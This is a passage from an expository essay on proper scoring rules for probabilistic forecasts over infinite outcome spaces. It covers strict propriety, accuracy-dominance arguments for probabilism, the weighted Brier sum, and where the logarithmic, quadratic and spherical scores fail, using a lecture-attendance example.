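for every allowed belief p. Here E_p[h] is the expectation of h for a forecaster with belief p. Set the penalty for report q at outcome x to H(q) + h(x) − E_q[h]. The right-hand side of the inequality is then the expected penalty of reporting q when one believes p, so the inequality is just the statement that the rule is proper.

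A proper scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when H, the expected penalty for an honest report, is strictly concave. To see why strict concavity is sufficient, suppose a forecaster with belief p could do equally well by reporting some other q. The expected penalty for reporting q would then equal H(p) under belief p and H(q) under belief q. Since this penalty is linear in the belief, it would equal the average of H(p) and H(q) under the belief halfway between p and q. But a strictly concave H is higher than that average at the halfway belief, so an honest report would have a higher expected penalty there than reporting q, which is impossible under a proper rule.

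The versions of this characterisation by McCarthy, Savage, and Hendrickson and Buehler covered only finite outcome spaces and probability densities. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved it for countably additive beliefs on general outcome spaces and made rigorous the version Savage had called "figurative". They treat scores as rewards, so their functions are convex instead of concave. Waghmare and Ziegel give the penalty form, which requires an honest report to have a finite expected penalty. The logarithmic score does not meet this condition for some beliefs about whole numbers.

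For the weighted Brier sum, H(p) is Σ 2⁻ⁿ p(Aₙ)(1 − p(Aₙ)). Each term is strictly concave in p(Aₙ), and any two different beliefs differ on at least one of the listed events, so H is strictly concave.

The characterisation turns the question of whether a strictly proper rule exists on a given space into the question of whether some strictly concave function has a supergradient at every allowed belief, which can be just as hard to answer. Strictly concave functions are easy to find, and one exists even for all finitely additive beliefs about all sets of whole numbers. The Axiom of Choice provides a coordinate system in which each belief has only finitely many nonzero coordinates, and minus the sum of their squares is strictly concave. This function also has a linear tangent at every belief. But a scoring rule needs each tangent to be the expectation of some function of the outcome, because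 that function gives the penalty once the outcome is known. Pruss's counting argument implies that no strictly concave function has tangents of that kind at every one of these beliefs.

Countably additive beliefs have their own difficulties, which Ovcharov (2018) explains in *Existence and Uniqueness of Proper Scoring Rules*. A belief is on the boundary if, in some direction, every step away from it, however small, makes a probability negative. At such a point a concave function has either no linear tangent or infinitely many. With finitely many outcomes, only beliefs that give some outcome probability 0 are on the boundary, but with infinitely many outcomes, all beliefs can be. The coin-flip lottery is on the boundary even though it gives every whole number a positive probability, because subtracting any fixed positive multiple of 1/n² from 1/2ⁿ gives a negative result for large n. Ovcharov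 also constructs a function that has exactly one tangent at some points, but the tangent there has no finite expectation under some of the allowed beliefs.

A designer who starts from a concave function still has to check its tangents. If a suitable countable algebra can be listed, the designer can write down the weighted Brier sum directly. The table lists the results, where N is the number of outcomes.

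| Events in the report | Beliefs allowed | Strictly proper rule? | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every subset of an infinite outcome space | All finitely additive | None | 2^(2^N) beliefs but only 2^N penalty functions | All sets of whole numbers |
| A countable algebra | All finitely additive | Exists | The weighted Brier sum grades every event, and its tail is negligible at every outcome | Sets of whole numbers that eventually repeat |
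| A countably generated family | All countably additive | Exists and is continuous | The weighted Brier sum grades a generating algebra, which fixes all other probabilities | Whole numbers, real numbers, finite texts |
| The product family on {0,1}^κ, where 2^κ exceeds κ^ω | All countably additive | None | At least 2^κ beliefs but at most κ^ω penalty functions | An arbitrary yes/no answer for every moment of an hour |

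## What to give up when no strictly proper rule exists

A designer who wants a report on every set of whole numbers and allows every finitely additive belief has to give something up. Philosophers have explored the options in the most detail, because they use scoring rules to try to show that a person's credences, or degrees of belief, ought to obey the axioms of probability.

### The accuracy argument

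Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.6 to the hall filling and also 0.6 to its not filling. Her quadratic penalties for the two statements add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not the hall fills. If she had reported 0.5 for each, the total would have been 0.50 either way. One report *dominates* another if its penalty is lower at every outcome, and *weakly dominates* it if its penalty is never higher and sometimes lower.

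A report is *coherent* if some finitely additive probability agrees with it on every event it covers. De Finetti's theorem shows that, under the Brier penalty with finitely many events, each incoherent report has a coherent one that dominates it, and nothing even weakly dominates a coherent report. Kelley (2022), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, describes later extensions to other strictly proper scores, and credits the philosopher James Joyce with turning such results into an argument for *probabilism* in 1998. Probabilism is the view that incoherent credences are irrational. In Joyce's argument, the penalty measures how far a person's credences are from the truth, rather than a loss of money, and incoherent credences are irrational because some coherent alternative is closer to the truth however the world turns out.

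Strict propriety ensures that no coherent report is dominated. If another report dominated the honest one, its expected penalty would be no higher, and a strictly proper rule doesn't allow that. The argument also needs a principle on which dominated credences are irrational. Nielsen discusses an artificial penalty under which every report is dominated by another, so treating all dominated credences as irrational would rule out every credence. On a more careful principle, credences are irrational only if they are dominated by an alternative that nothing else even weakly dominates.

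The standard theorems assume finitely many propositions. Nielsen considers this a serious gap, because scientists routinely assign probabilities to infinitely many events and de Finetti's betting argument has no such restriction. People can also easily have infinitely many credences. Kelley (2023), in *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, gives the example of someone who, for every n, assigns probability 1/2ⁿ to n flips of a fair coin all landing heads.

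### Rewarding only coherence

Nielsen replaces strict propriety with *quasi-strict propriety*. No report may have a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and every incoherent report must have a higher one, but other coherent reports may tie with it. He also requires that, for any coherent believer, the expected penalty vary continuously over the coherent reports. The penalties for each coherent report must have an upper bound, which can differ between reports. Nielsen admits that he has no principled defence of this bound, but his proof needs it.

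Under these conditions he recovers both halves of the finite result for credences about all subsets of an outcome space of any size. His first theorem is that every incoherent report is dominated by some coherent one. His second is that nothing even weakly dominates a coherent report.

To prove the first theorem, Nielsen searches for a report that dominates a given incoherent report c. Every coherent believer expects a lower penalty from her own report than from c, by a margin we can call her advantage. Nielsen picks the believer with the smallest advantage and shows that her report beats c by at least that much at every outcome. If it didn't at some outcome, a believer who gave that outcome slightly more probability would have a smaller advantage. In the example of the hall, the believer who gives each statement 0.5 has the smallest advantage, (0.5 − 0.6)² + (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.02, which is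 the difference between the penalties of 0.52 and 0.50.

A rule can meet all three conditions without rewarding honesty at all. Nielsen's own example gives every coherent report a penalty of 0 and every incoherent report a penalty of 1. A forecaster who is sure that nobody will come could report that the hall is certain to fill and still receive a penalty of 0. Since the penalty doesn't depend on how many people come, it is hard to see it as a measure of accuracy. Nielsen also gives a less trivial example, due to Pruss, which grades coherent reports only on events made up of two chosen outcomes. Nielsen calls constructing better examples a difficult problem that he has not fully resolved.

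A designer can improve on the trivial rule with the weighted Brier sum. Each coherent report gets a penalty equal to its weighted Brier sum over a countable list of events, a sum that never exceeds 1, and every incoherent report gets a penalty of 2. This rule satisfies Nielsen's conditions and rewards honesty about every event on the list and no others. But it gives the accuracy argument little support, because every coherent report dominates every incoherent one, regardless of how sensible either is. Nielsen also counts rules with this feature as trivial.

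Critics can object that quasi-strict propriety is biased, since it lets coherent reports tie with each other but never with incoherent ones. Nielsen replies that his theorems assume less than the arguments for finite cases did, and that critics who insist on strict propriety are asking for a measure that doesn't exist. He also questions the usual reason for wanting strictness, that a rational person should not expect other credences to be more accurate than her own, because this principle still allows ties in expected accuracy.

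The last reply is also a problem for Nielsen, because it gives no reason to forbid ties with incoherent reports. As Kelley points out, Nielsen needs an argument that excludes those ties without excluding ties between coherent reports, and the existing arguments support either a weaker condition or the full strict one. A defender might say that coherent credences are at least candidates for being rational, while incoherent ones are controversial. Every kind of propriety already relies on some such distinction. *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, by Pruss, states propriety as a guarantee for a belief p only "if p is a probability". But anyone who accepts the distinction has already accepted most of probabilism. Nielsen considers whether his argument could still reassure people who believe in probabilism on other grounds, but concedes that this would not suit philosophers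 who want to derive every norm of rational belief from accuracy.

### Adding up infinitely many penalties

Another option is to keep the quadratic score for each event and change how the scores are combined. The simplest way is to add them with equal weights, but the total can be infinite. In one of Kelley's examples, the events are "the number is at most N" for N = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A believer in the fair lottery coherently gives each of them probability 0. When the number n comes up, every event with N ≥ n is true, and she gets a penalty of 1 for each, so her total is infinite. Someone who is certain that the number will be 12 is wrong only about the events between 12 and n, so his total is the distance between 12 and n. That distance is finite for every n, so his wild guess dominates her belief.

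Countable additivity doesn't prevent this. In another of Kelley's examples, a person gives probability 1/√(N + 1) to "the number is at least N". If the number is n, each false event with N > n adds 1/(N + 1) to her penalty, so the total is infinite. Schervish and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring a finite expected penalty. The problem also disappears when exactly one of the events must happen, as with "ticket 1 wins", "ticket 2 wins" and so on. Kelley proves that for countable lists of this kind, a report is undominated exactly when it is coherent, under the quadratic score and many others.

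For richer lists of events, every report can be weakly dominated except those that are certain of a single outcome. Kelley and Neth show this in *Accuracy and Infinity* for countable lists that include every finite set of outcomes. They assume that the total penalty is a weighted sum of penalties for the separate events, and that each of these penalties is 0 only for a credence that matches the truth. They also assume that any infinite collection of the weights has an infinite sum, as equal weights do.

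The list includes {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5} and so on, which all contain outcome 1 but not outcome 2. A report can have a finite penalty at outcome 1 only if its probabilities for these sets approach 1. But these sets are all false at outcome 2, so the same report has an infinite penalty there. The same holds for any other pair, so no report has a finite penalty at more than one outcome. A person who gives probability ½ to each of 1 and 2 gets an infinite penalty whatever happens. If she became certain of 1, she would do better when 1 comes up and no worse otherwise, so the measure is not even quasi-strictly proper.

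Kelley and Neth see this as a dilemma for subjective Bayesians, who consider any coherent credences permissible. These Bayesians must either restrict the propositions a person may have credences about, or accept that accuracy-dominated credences are sometimes permissible. Restricting people to finitely many propositions would be awkward, because many theorems Bayesians rely on, such as those about how people with different starting credences come to agree, need infinitely many.

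The choice of zero point matters too. Park and Jung, in *Infinite Opinion Sets and Relative Accuracy*, treat accuracy as a reward and give a perfect credence a positive amount. For example, the reward for each credence might be ¼ minus its squared error. On a finite list, the extra ¼ per event doesn't affect who scores higher. In an infinite lottery with countably additive probabilities, however, the tickets' probabilities shrink towards 0 and all but one of the tickets lose, so the reward for nearly every credence is close to ¼. Park and Jung prove that the total reward for any such set of credences is infinite at every outcome. Suppose one person assigns the probabilities of the coin-flip lottery and another swaps those of tickets 1 and 2. If ticket 1 wins, the first person was closer to the truth, but both get an infinite reward.

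The argument for requiring a positive amount is that a person who adds 900 confident and correct credences to an existing 100 should not become less accurate. That may be sensible for comparing people with opinions on different matters. The requirement is unnecessary if all forecasters answer the same questions, and if they choose their own, it would reward them for adding questions just to raise their scores.

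Weights with a finite sum, as in the weighted Brier sum, keep every total finite. Kelley reports a theorem by Sean Walsh that the weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on restore both halves of the finite result for any countable list. If the events "at most 0", "at most 1", "at most 2" and so on get these weights in order, the believer in the fair lottery gets a penalty of 1/2ⁿ when n comes up. Certainty of 12 gets a smaller penalty than hers for every number up to 12, the same penalty at 13, and a larger one from 14 onwards. She is certain that the number will be above 13, so she no longer has a reason to report certainty of 12.

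But somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice can decide who wins. Suppose one forecaster has errors of 0.1 and 0.5 on two events and a rival has errors of 0.4 and 0.1. With weights ½ and ¼, their penalties are 0.0675 and 0.0825, so the first forecaster wins. With the weights swapped, the penalties are 0.1275 and 0.045, and the rival wins. Equal weights are impossible, for the same reason that a countably additive lottery on the whole numbers can't be fair. De Finetti's complaint about a formal axiom that imposes an opinion applies here too, though the opinion is now about which events matter. Kelley objects that every credence should have some minimum importance. This is a good objection if the aim is to measure the accuracy of all of a person's credences. The organiser of a lecture needn't worry about it, because he cares more about some events than others.

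With uncountably many events, Kelley replaces the sum with an integral. Some collections of events may contribute nothing to the integral, and Nielsen notes that the dominating report is then guaranteed to be coherent only on the remaining events.

### Penalties that are not single numbers

Pruss's counting proof works because there are too few penalty functions, so he has also tried a richer kind of penalty. Each penalty is a table, which mathematicians call a *net*, with one entry for every finite algebra of events. The entry is the ordinary quadratic penalty summed over that algebra. One table is lower than another if its entries are lower for some finite algebra and for every finite algebra containing it.

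This makes strict propriety easy to prove. Suppose a forecaster believes p but reports q, and the two differ on an event A. In every finite algebra that contains A, her expected penalty exceeds that of an honest report by at least (p(A) − q(A))². The honest report therefore has the lower table of expected penalties. The proof covers all finitely additive beliefs about all sets of outcomes. It also covers the arbitrary records of coughing, because it takes expectations only of individual entries in the table.

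The tables have another advantage. A report should get a lower penalty than another if it is closer to the truth on some events and no further from it on the rest. Pruss proved that no rule with real-valued penalties can guarantee this when the outcome space is infinite and every set of outcomes is an event. A version of the tables that he sketched on his blog does guarantee it (Pruss 2021).

Once the outcome is known, though, it may be impossible to rank two tables. Suppose the number 12 comes up, and one person believed in a fair draw from the even numbers while another believed in a fair draw from the odd numbers. On the algebra of 16 events built from {12}, the other even numbers, and two equal halves of the odd numbers, the first person gets a penalty of 8 and the second gets 6. Splitting the other even numbers into four equal parts, by their remainders on division by 8, changes the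 penalties to 40 and 48, which reverses the order. Then splitting the odd numbers into eight equal parts reverses it again, and further splits can keep reversing it forever.

The blog version forces a ranking by using an ultrafilter to decide which algebras count. This turns each table into a single value in an extended number system. But the forecasting problem gives no reason to choose one ultrafilter over another, and the organiser can't pay anyone in such values. If he picks one entry of the table and pays by it, he is again grading only finitely many events. Pruss also left open whether this approach supports an argument for probabilism.

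Park and Jung's simpler solution is to compare two people's credences event by event and add up the differences, instead of subtracting one infinite total from another. In the case of the swapped probabilities, only the first two tickets make a difference. When ticket 1 wins, the squared errors on those tickets are 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125 for the person who believes in the coin-flip lottery and 0.5625 + 0.25 = 0.8125 for the other, so the first person is ahead by 0.5. The idea comes from Mark Colyvan's treatment of two gambles that both have infinite expected winnings, though one pays a dollar more at every outcome. Comparing them outcome by outcome ranks that one higher. Park and Jung show that if the score for each event is strictly proper, then on a countable list of mutually exclusive answers every countably additive believer expects her own credences to come out ahead.

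Outside such lists, the differences may not have a sum. Suppose a coin is tossed infinitely often and always lands heads. One forecaster was certain of heads on the odd-numbered tosses and tails on the even-numbered tosses, and the other was certain of the reverse. The first forecaster's lead alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and we could make either forecaster win by any margin by counting the tosses in a different order.

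Someone might also give up measuring accuracy and only rank credences as more or less accurate at each outcome. Kelley mentions that Snow Zhang, in an unpublished manuscript, has proved very general impossibility results for such rankings.

### Scoring one question at a time

Kelley (2023) accepts that some collections of credences may have no legitimate measure of accuracy, so she evaluates credences within *contexts*. A context is the set of propositions relevant to some question. For example, a person pricing a flight to Mexico can ignore her credences about squirrels. Only contexts with a legitimate measure count. An alternative set of credences beats a person's own if it dominates them in some such context and they do not even weakly dominate it in any other. Credences are irrational if some alternative beats them and nothing beats that alternative.

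If the finite argument works and every legitimate measure is strictly proper, then the credences that fail this test are exactly the incoherent ones, however many propositions there are. Any incoherent credences are already incoherent on some finite set of events. The finite theorem provides better credences on that set, and these can always be extended coherently to the remaining events. Coherent credences pass the test because strict propriety protects them in every context. Kelley also proves a version that uses a form of quasi-strict propriety together with continuity.

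The finite part of this has a precedent in a 2009 proof by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane that a report on any number of events is coherent exactly when nothing dominates any finite part of it. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (2013) has a related result for forecasts of quantities. Kelley and Neth had objected to relying on finite parts, since a state of mind can be irrational even if each part of it is fine, and the restriction seemed arbitrary. Kelley answers that her test includes every context in which accuracy is defined, including all the person's credences together if accuracy is defined for them.

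This is the most convincing repair of the accuracy argument, because it needs neither shrinking weights nor a new kind of number. It gives no overall score for a report, but the organiser can still use the idea. He collects probabilities for every event on a countable list, draws one event at random, with chance 1/2ⁿ for event n, and scores only that event with the quadratic rule. The forecaster's expected penalty is the same as under the weighted Brier sum, and the organiser only has to find out whether one event happened.

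### Requiring countable additivity

The remaining option is to admit only countably additive beliefs. A strictly proper rule then exists for every countably generated family of events. The rule does not guarantee that honest reporting is the best strategy for a forecaster who believes in the fair lottery, but someone organising a lecture is unlikely to hire such a forecaster.

Requiring countable additivity helps the accuracy argument less. Pruss's strictly proper spherical rule for whole numbers gives every incoherent report a penalty of 1 − 1/(2n) when n comes up. For a countably additive report q to do at least as well at every outcome, each q(n) would have to be at least r/(2n), where r is the square root of the sum of q's squared probabilities. This is impossible, because ½ + ¼ + ⅙ + … is infinite and the probabilities q(n) add up to 1. So no coherent report dominates any incoherent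 one.

Nielsen's proof fails here because it requires a believer whose advantage over the incoherent report is the smallest, and no such believer exists. Someone who believes in a fair draw from the numbers 1 to m has an advantage of less than 1/√m, so the advantage approaches 0 as m grows but never reaches it. The beliefs that would attain the minimum are merely finitely additive, and this option excludes them.

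The lack of a strictly proper rule for all finitely additive beliefs is a poor reason to think that rational beliefs must be countably additive. The argument would be that a rational person should expect her own credences to be more accurate than any others, and no measure of accuracy makes this true for all finitely additive beliefs, so some of those beliefs must be irrational. But the same argument would make some countably additive beliefs irrational too, because no strictly proper rule covers everyone who is certain of one particular record of coughing. It would also make the rationality of a belief depend on how many events are scored, since a strictly proper rule does cover believers in the fair lottery when the list of events is countable. Easwaran's comparison of lotteries is a better reason to accept countable additivity, because it concerns the beliefs themselves.

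## Scoring whole-number and other countable outcomes

If the organiser assumes that his forecaster's beliefs are countably additive, he can score attendance with the same logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores he would use for a few attendance bands. The forecaster reports a probability q(n) for every whole number n, in practice by giving a formula, and these probabilities add up to 1. The same method works for finite texts and any other outcomes that can be numbered. But the logarithmic score doesn't cover all of these beliefs. The quadratic and spherical scores do, but they can leave a forecaster with almost no reason to be honest.

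### The quadratic and spherical scores

When n people come, the quadratic penalty is the sum of the squared gaps between the reported probabilities and the outcome, which simplifies to

1 − 2q(n) + Σ q(i)².

The last sum is at most 1, so the penalty lies between 0 and 2. A forecaster with belief p has the expected penalty

1 − 2 Σ p(n)q(n) + Σ q(n)² = 1 − Σ p(n)² + Σ (p(n) − q(n))².

All of these sums are finite, so we can rearrange them. Only the last one, the regret, depends on how the report differs from the belief, and it is zero only if q(n) = p(n) for every n. The quadratic score is therefore strictly proper for every countably additive belief about whole numbers, including beliefs with an infinite mean. In the coin-flip lottery, for example, an honest report has an expected penalty of 2/3, and swapping the probabilities of 1 and 2 adds 2 × (¼)² = 0.125.

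The spherical score is strictly proper for the same beliefs, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Its regret is ‖p‖ (1 − cos θ), where p is the belief, ‖p‖ is the square root of Σ p(n)², and θ is the angle between the belief and the report as vectors. For the swap in the coin-flip lottery, the regret is 0.108.

Statisticians who fit models to counts often report several scores together. *Weighted-Average Least Squares for Negative Binomial Regression* (2024), for example, uses the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores. All three ignore the order of the numbers, so if 120 people come, a forecaster who was certain of 121 gets the same penalty as one who was certain of 5,000. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024), which deals with the number of earthquakes in a given area, period and magnitude range, also describes the ranked probability score. This score adds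 up the quadratic penalties for "at most 0", "at most 1", "at most 2" and so on, so a forecaster who was certain of 121 would get a smaller penalty than one who was certain of 5,000.

### Where the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic penalty for reporting q when the outcome is n is −ln q(n). If the forecaster's belief is p, the expected penalty for an honest report is −Σ p(n) ln p(n), the *entropy* of the belief. The regret is the expected penalty of the actual report minus the entropy, which is undefined if both are infinite.

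They can both be infinite for a perfectly ordinary countably additive belief. Mishura and Ralchenko (2025), in *Differential Shannon and Rényi entropies revisited*, give the example

p(n) = 1 / (L n (ln n)²) for n = 2, 3, 4, …,

where L is about 2.11 and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The numbers 2 and 3 have probabilities of about 0.49 and 0.13, but the probabilities of large numbers shrink very slowly. The chance of a number above a million is about 3%, and the chance of a number above 10¹⁰⁰ is still about 0.2%. An honest forecaster's penalty when n comes up is

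ln L + ln n + 2 ln ln n.

The average of the middle term, ln n, is the sum of p(n) ln n = 1/(L n ln n) over all n. That sum grows without limit, roughly like (ln ln n)/L. The other two terms have finite averages, so the entropy is infinite.

No other report does better. Since ln x is at most x − 1, each term p(n) ln(p(n)/q(n)) is at least p(n) − q(n). If we sum both expected penalties only up to any number m, the penalty for reporting q is therefore at most 1 below the penalty for the honest report p. The honest report's penalty grows without limit as m increases, so q's does too. The forecaster's expected penalty is infinite whatever she reports, including the coin-flip lottery. The logarithmic score is therefore proper but not strictly proper for the class of all countably additive beliefs.

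*Persuasive Privacy* (2026) omits this exception when it states that the score is strictly proper for all distributions on countably many points, and Waghmare and Ziegel make a similarly general statement. The usual proof relies on Gibbs' inequality, by which no report has a lower expected penalty than the entropy. The inequality holds for every belief, but the entropy must be finite for the honest report to be the only one that attains equality. The omission is harmless for distributions on two points, which *Persuasive Privacy* also considers. Gneiting and Raftery avoid the problem by requiring that an honest report have a finite expected score.

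Restricting the class to beliefs with finite entropy fixes the problem. The regret is then Σ p(n) ln(p(n)/q(n)), which is zero only for the honest report. Baccetti and Visser (2012), in *Infinite Shannon entropy*, show that the restriction is mild, because the entropy is finite whenever the average of ln n is. This follows from Gibbs' inequality, which says that the entropy can't be larger than the expected penalty of any report. A report with probabilities proportional to 1/n² has an expected penalty of about 0.50 plus twice the average of ln n. That average is finite for every belief with a finite mean. It is also finite for many beliefs with an infinite mean, such as the one that gives probability ½ to an attendance of 2, ¼ to 4, ⅛ to 8 and so on, which has an entropy of 1.39.

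Baccetti and Visser also find that if the exponent 2 in the example is replaced by 1 + u, the entropy is infinite for u above 0 and up to 1, and finite for any larger u. By the conditions in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026), the entropy is always finite when probabilities fall off like 1/nᵃ for any a above 1. An organiser will hardly ever meet a forecaster whose beliefs have infinite entropy. Even in the example, the numbers between a million and 10¹⁰⁰ together add only about 1.6 to the expected penalty, and any upper limit on attendance makes the entropy finite.

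A designer can still cover such a belief by scoring the report q relative to a fixed benchmark r, with the penalty ln(r(n)/q(n)). If r is that belief, a forecaster who holds it and reports it honestly always gets 0, and every other report has a positive expected penalty. Schervish and colleagues use the same device for forecasts of a quantity x. The squared error (x − q)² works only for beliefs under which both x and x² have finite means, but after subtracting x² the rule works for all beliefs under which x has a finite mean. However, no single benchmark covers every belief about whole numbers. Because r(n) shrinks towards 0, some belief gives a sequence of rare numbers so much more probability than r does that honestly reporting it has an expected penalty of minus infinity, and other reports then tie with the honest one.

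### Beliefs that agree on every single number

Merely finitely additive beliefs cause a different problem, because the probabilities of single numbers don't determine them. If one forecaster believes the number is drawn fairly from the even numbers and another believes it is drawn fairly from the odd numbers, both report 0 for every number, although they disagree completely about whether the number will be even. The theorem of Schervish and colleagues on sums of strictly proper scores applies here, but it guarantees only that each forecaster does best by honestly reporting her probabilities for single numbers.

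If the organiser requires the reported probabilities to add up to 1, neither forecaster can be honest, and each one's best response depends on the score. In any such report, q(n) shrinks towards 0 as n grows, and each forecaster is certain that the number will exceed any given limit.

- Her expected quadratic penalty is 1 + Σ q(n)². She can always reduce it by spreading the report over more numbers, but she can never get it down to 1, so she has no best report.
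- Her expected spherical penalty is 1 for every report, so she has no reason to prefer one to another.
- Her expected logarithmic penalty is infinite for every report.

With the logarithmic score, an honest forecast can even be the worst one available. An example from Schervish and colleagues works as follows when n comes from the fair lottery. The forecaster must predict the quantity x = 1/n. Her expectation of x is 0, because she is certain that n will exceed any limit. For a forecast q, the logarithmic penalty for a quantity between 0 and 1 is

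x ln(x/q) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − q)).

Since x is never exactly 0, the honest forecast of 0 gets an infinite penalty at every outcome. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 have expected penalties of about 0.01 and 0.001.

The organiser can distinguish the believers in even and odd draws by also asking for the probability of "even" and scoring it quadratically. One answers 1 and the other 0, and each would have a regret of 1 if she gave the other's answer. But someone who believes in a fair draw from the multiples of 4 still gives the same reports as someone who believes in a fair draw from the remaining even numbers. Adding any finite number of events doesn't solve the problem, because they divide the whole numbers into finitely many groups, at least one of which is infinite. If that group is split into two infinite halves, a belief spread over one half gives every scored event the same probability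 as a belief spread over the other. A countable list of added events distinguishes more pairs of beliefs, but the counting argument shows that it can't distinguish them all.

### Strict propriety with almost no incentive

Suppose again that the forecaster's beliefs are countably additive, and that she considers N numbers equally likely and rules out all others. The table gives her regret for two dishonest reports, with the values for N = 10,000.

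| What she reports as equally likely | Quadratic | Spherical | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| N entirely different numbers | 2/N = 0.0002 | 1/√N = 0.01 | infinite |
| Her own N numbers and N others | 1/(2N) = 0.00005 | 0.29/√N = 0.0029 | ln 2 = 0.69 |

The quadratic entry in the top row is the sum of the squares of 2N gaps of 1/N each, or 2/N. For the spherical score, the two lists have no number in common, so they are at right angles and the regret is the length of the forecaster's belief, 1/√N. If N is 10,000 and the organiser pays $100 minus $100 times the penalty, a forecaster who moves all her probability to numbers she considers impossible expects to lose 2 cents under the quadratic score and $1 under the spherical score. Both rules are strictly proper, but a loss of 2 cents may be too small to make her think about her answer.

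Larger stakes help only if the organiser knows roughly how uncertain the forecaster is. Multiplying the quadratic penalty by 5,000 would raise the regret in the top row to 1, but a forecaster who is certain of one number and wrong would then get a penalty of 10,000.

In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove an upper bound on regret when the number of outcomes is finite. Each report has a list of penalties, one per outcome. If the Euclidean distance between any two of these lists is at most M, the regret is at most M times the Euclidean distance between the report and the belief. When the report and the belief are spread evenly over two separate sets of N = 10,000 numbers, the distance between them is √(2/N), or about 0.014. For the spherical score, M is √2, so the bound is 0.02, twice the actual regret.

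But M can grow with the number of outcomes even if every penalty stays between 0 and 1, so the top row is not the best a bounded rule can do. Suppose the forecaster names a set of k numbers and gets a penalty of ½ − 1/(2k) if the outcome is in the set and 1 if it isn't. She may also name all the whole numbers, for a flat penalty of ½. If she considers N numbers equally likely, she does best to name exactly those. Naming N others instead gives a regret of more than ½, however large N is. If she reports full probabilities, the organiser can work out which set is best for them and apply the penalty for that set. Foster and Hart describe how any decision problem generates a proper rule in this way. Adding the quadratic score makes the rule strictly proper.

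The bottom row is harder to improve. Suppose a proper rule has penalties between 0 and 1, and we start with a set of 2ᴷ equally likely numbers. We halve the set, then halve each half, and continue down to single numbers. At each halving, a forecaster who believes the number is in one half but reports the whole set has some regret. Because the expected penalty of any fixed report is linear in the belief, the honest expected penalty for the whole set exceeds the average for its two halves by exactly the average regret of these forecasters. The honest expected penalty can fall by at most 1 over all K rounds, so the average regrets add up to at most 1, and in at least one round the average regret is at most 1/K. With about a million numbers, K is 20, so some forecaster who knows which half of a set contains the answer gains at most 0.05 by reporting that half instead of the whole set. With more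 numbers, the gain can be as small as we like.

Under the logarithmic score, information that halves a set of equally likely numbers is worth ln 2, about 0.69, whatever the size of the set. This is possible only because the penalty has no upper limit. The expected penalty for an honest report on 2ᴷ equally likely numbers is K ln 2, which grows without limit as K increases.

Under the logarithmic score, however, a single surprise can outweigh a long record. Suppose that at 999 lectures out of 1,000, one forecaster gives the actual attendance 1.1 times the probability her rival does. Her total penalty for those lectures is lower by 95. At the remaining lecture she gives the actual attendance a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ and her rival gives it 1%, so her penalty there is higher by 110. She loses overall, whereas under the quadratic score her penalty for that lecture could have been at most 2. Whether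 she deserves to lose depends on what the forecasts are for. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score when the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters. An insurer probably cares about that difference, but an organiser who only has to put out chairs may not.

Forecasters often run a simulation many times and use the share of runs that produce each count as its probability. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) warns that the logarithmic penalty is then infinite if the observed count never appeared in the simulation. This can happen even when the forecaster's beliefs are correct, because a count with a true probability of 0.001 is missing from 1,000 independent runs about 37% of the time. The paper suggests the ranked probability score as an alternative that is less sensitive to extreme observations. However, this score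 barely distinguishes a belief spread evenly over odd numbers from one spread evenly over the neighbouring even numbers.

A forecaster can also avoid infinite penalties by giving a little probability to every number. If she puts 99% of her report on the wrong 10,000 numbers and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the right ones, her regret is ln 100, or about 4.6, instead of infinite. She should do this herself, and only if she really thinks every number is possible. If the organiser mixes 1% of some standard distribution into every report before scoring it, the rule is no longer proper, because she can do better by adjusting her report to offset the mixture. For instance, if the standard distribution on a yes/no question is 50–50, a forecaster who believes the probability of yes is 0.7 would report about 0.702.

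## Scoring real-valued quantities without an upper limit

The lecture should end at nine o'clock, and the organiser wants to know how many minutes late it will finish. The answer can be any real number, with no upper limit, and is negative if the lecture ends early. Most forecasters will give every exact value, such as 3.1416 minutes, a probability of 0. If the organiser applies the scores for counts to these point probabilities, they all get an infinite logarithmic penalty and a quadratic penalty of 1 whatever happens, so a forecaster who expects a punctual speaker scores the same as one who expects a rambling speaker.

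Countable additivity solves this problem for whole numbers. But an interval of real numbers contains uncountably many values, so its probability is not the sum of their individual probabilities. The weighted Brier sum still works, but the organiser would have to list the rational end times in an arbitrary order. The rules that forecasters use in practice are based on a density or the cumulative distribution.

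### Scoring a density

A density f gives the probability of an interval as the area under f over that interval. If the lecture ends x minutes late, the logarithmic penalty is −ln f(x). Suppose the forecaster reports a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If the lecture ends 3 minutes late, the density at that value is 0.067 per minute, so the penalty is 2.71. The regret of reporting f when the forecaster believes g is ∫ g(x) ln(g(x)/f(x)) dx. As with counts, the score is strictly proper only for beliefs under which an honest report has a finite expected penalty.

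A density depends on the unit of measurement. The same density is 60 times as high per hour as per minute, so switching from minutes to hours lowers the penalty by ln 60, or about 4.1. This does no harm if every report makes the same switch, but forecasters who could choose their own units could lower their penalties by choosing larger ones. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore define the score relative to a fixed *reference measure*, which assigns a size to sets of outcomes. For real numbers, the usual reference measure is length. For whole numbers, it is the number of elements, which gives the ordinary logarithmic score for counts.

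The score fails when a forecaster gives positive probability to a single value. Suppose the caretaker often switches off the lights at nine sharp, and the forecaster gives probability ½ to the lecture ending exactly then. No density can represent this belief, because the area over a single point is always zero. She can approximate it by spreading the ½ over an interval around nine. If the lecture does end at nine, her penalty is −3.4 for an interval one second wide and −10.3 for one a thousandth of a second wide. A narrower interval is always better, so she has no best report.

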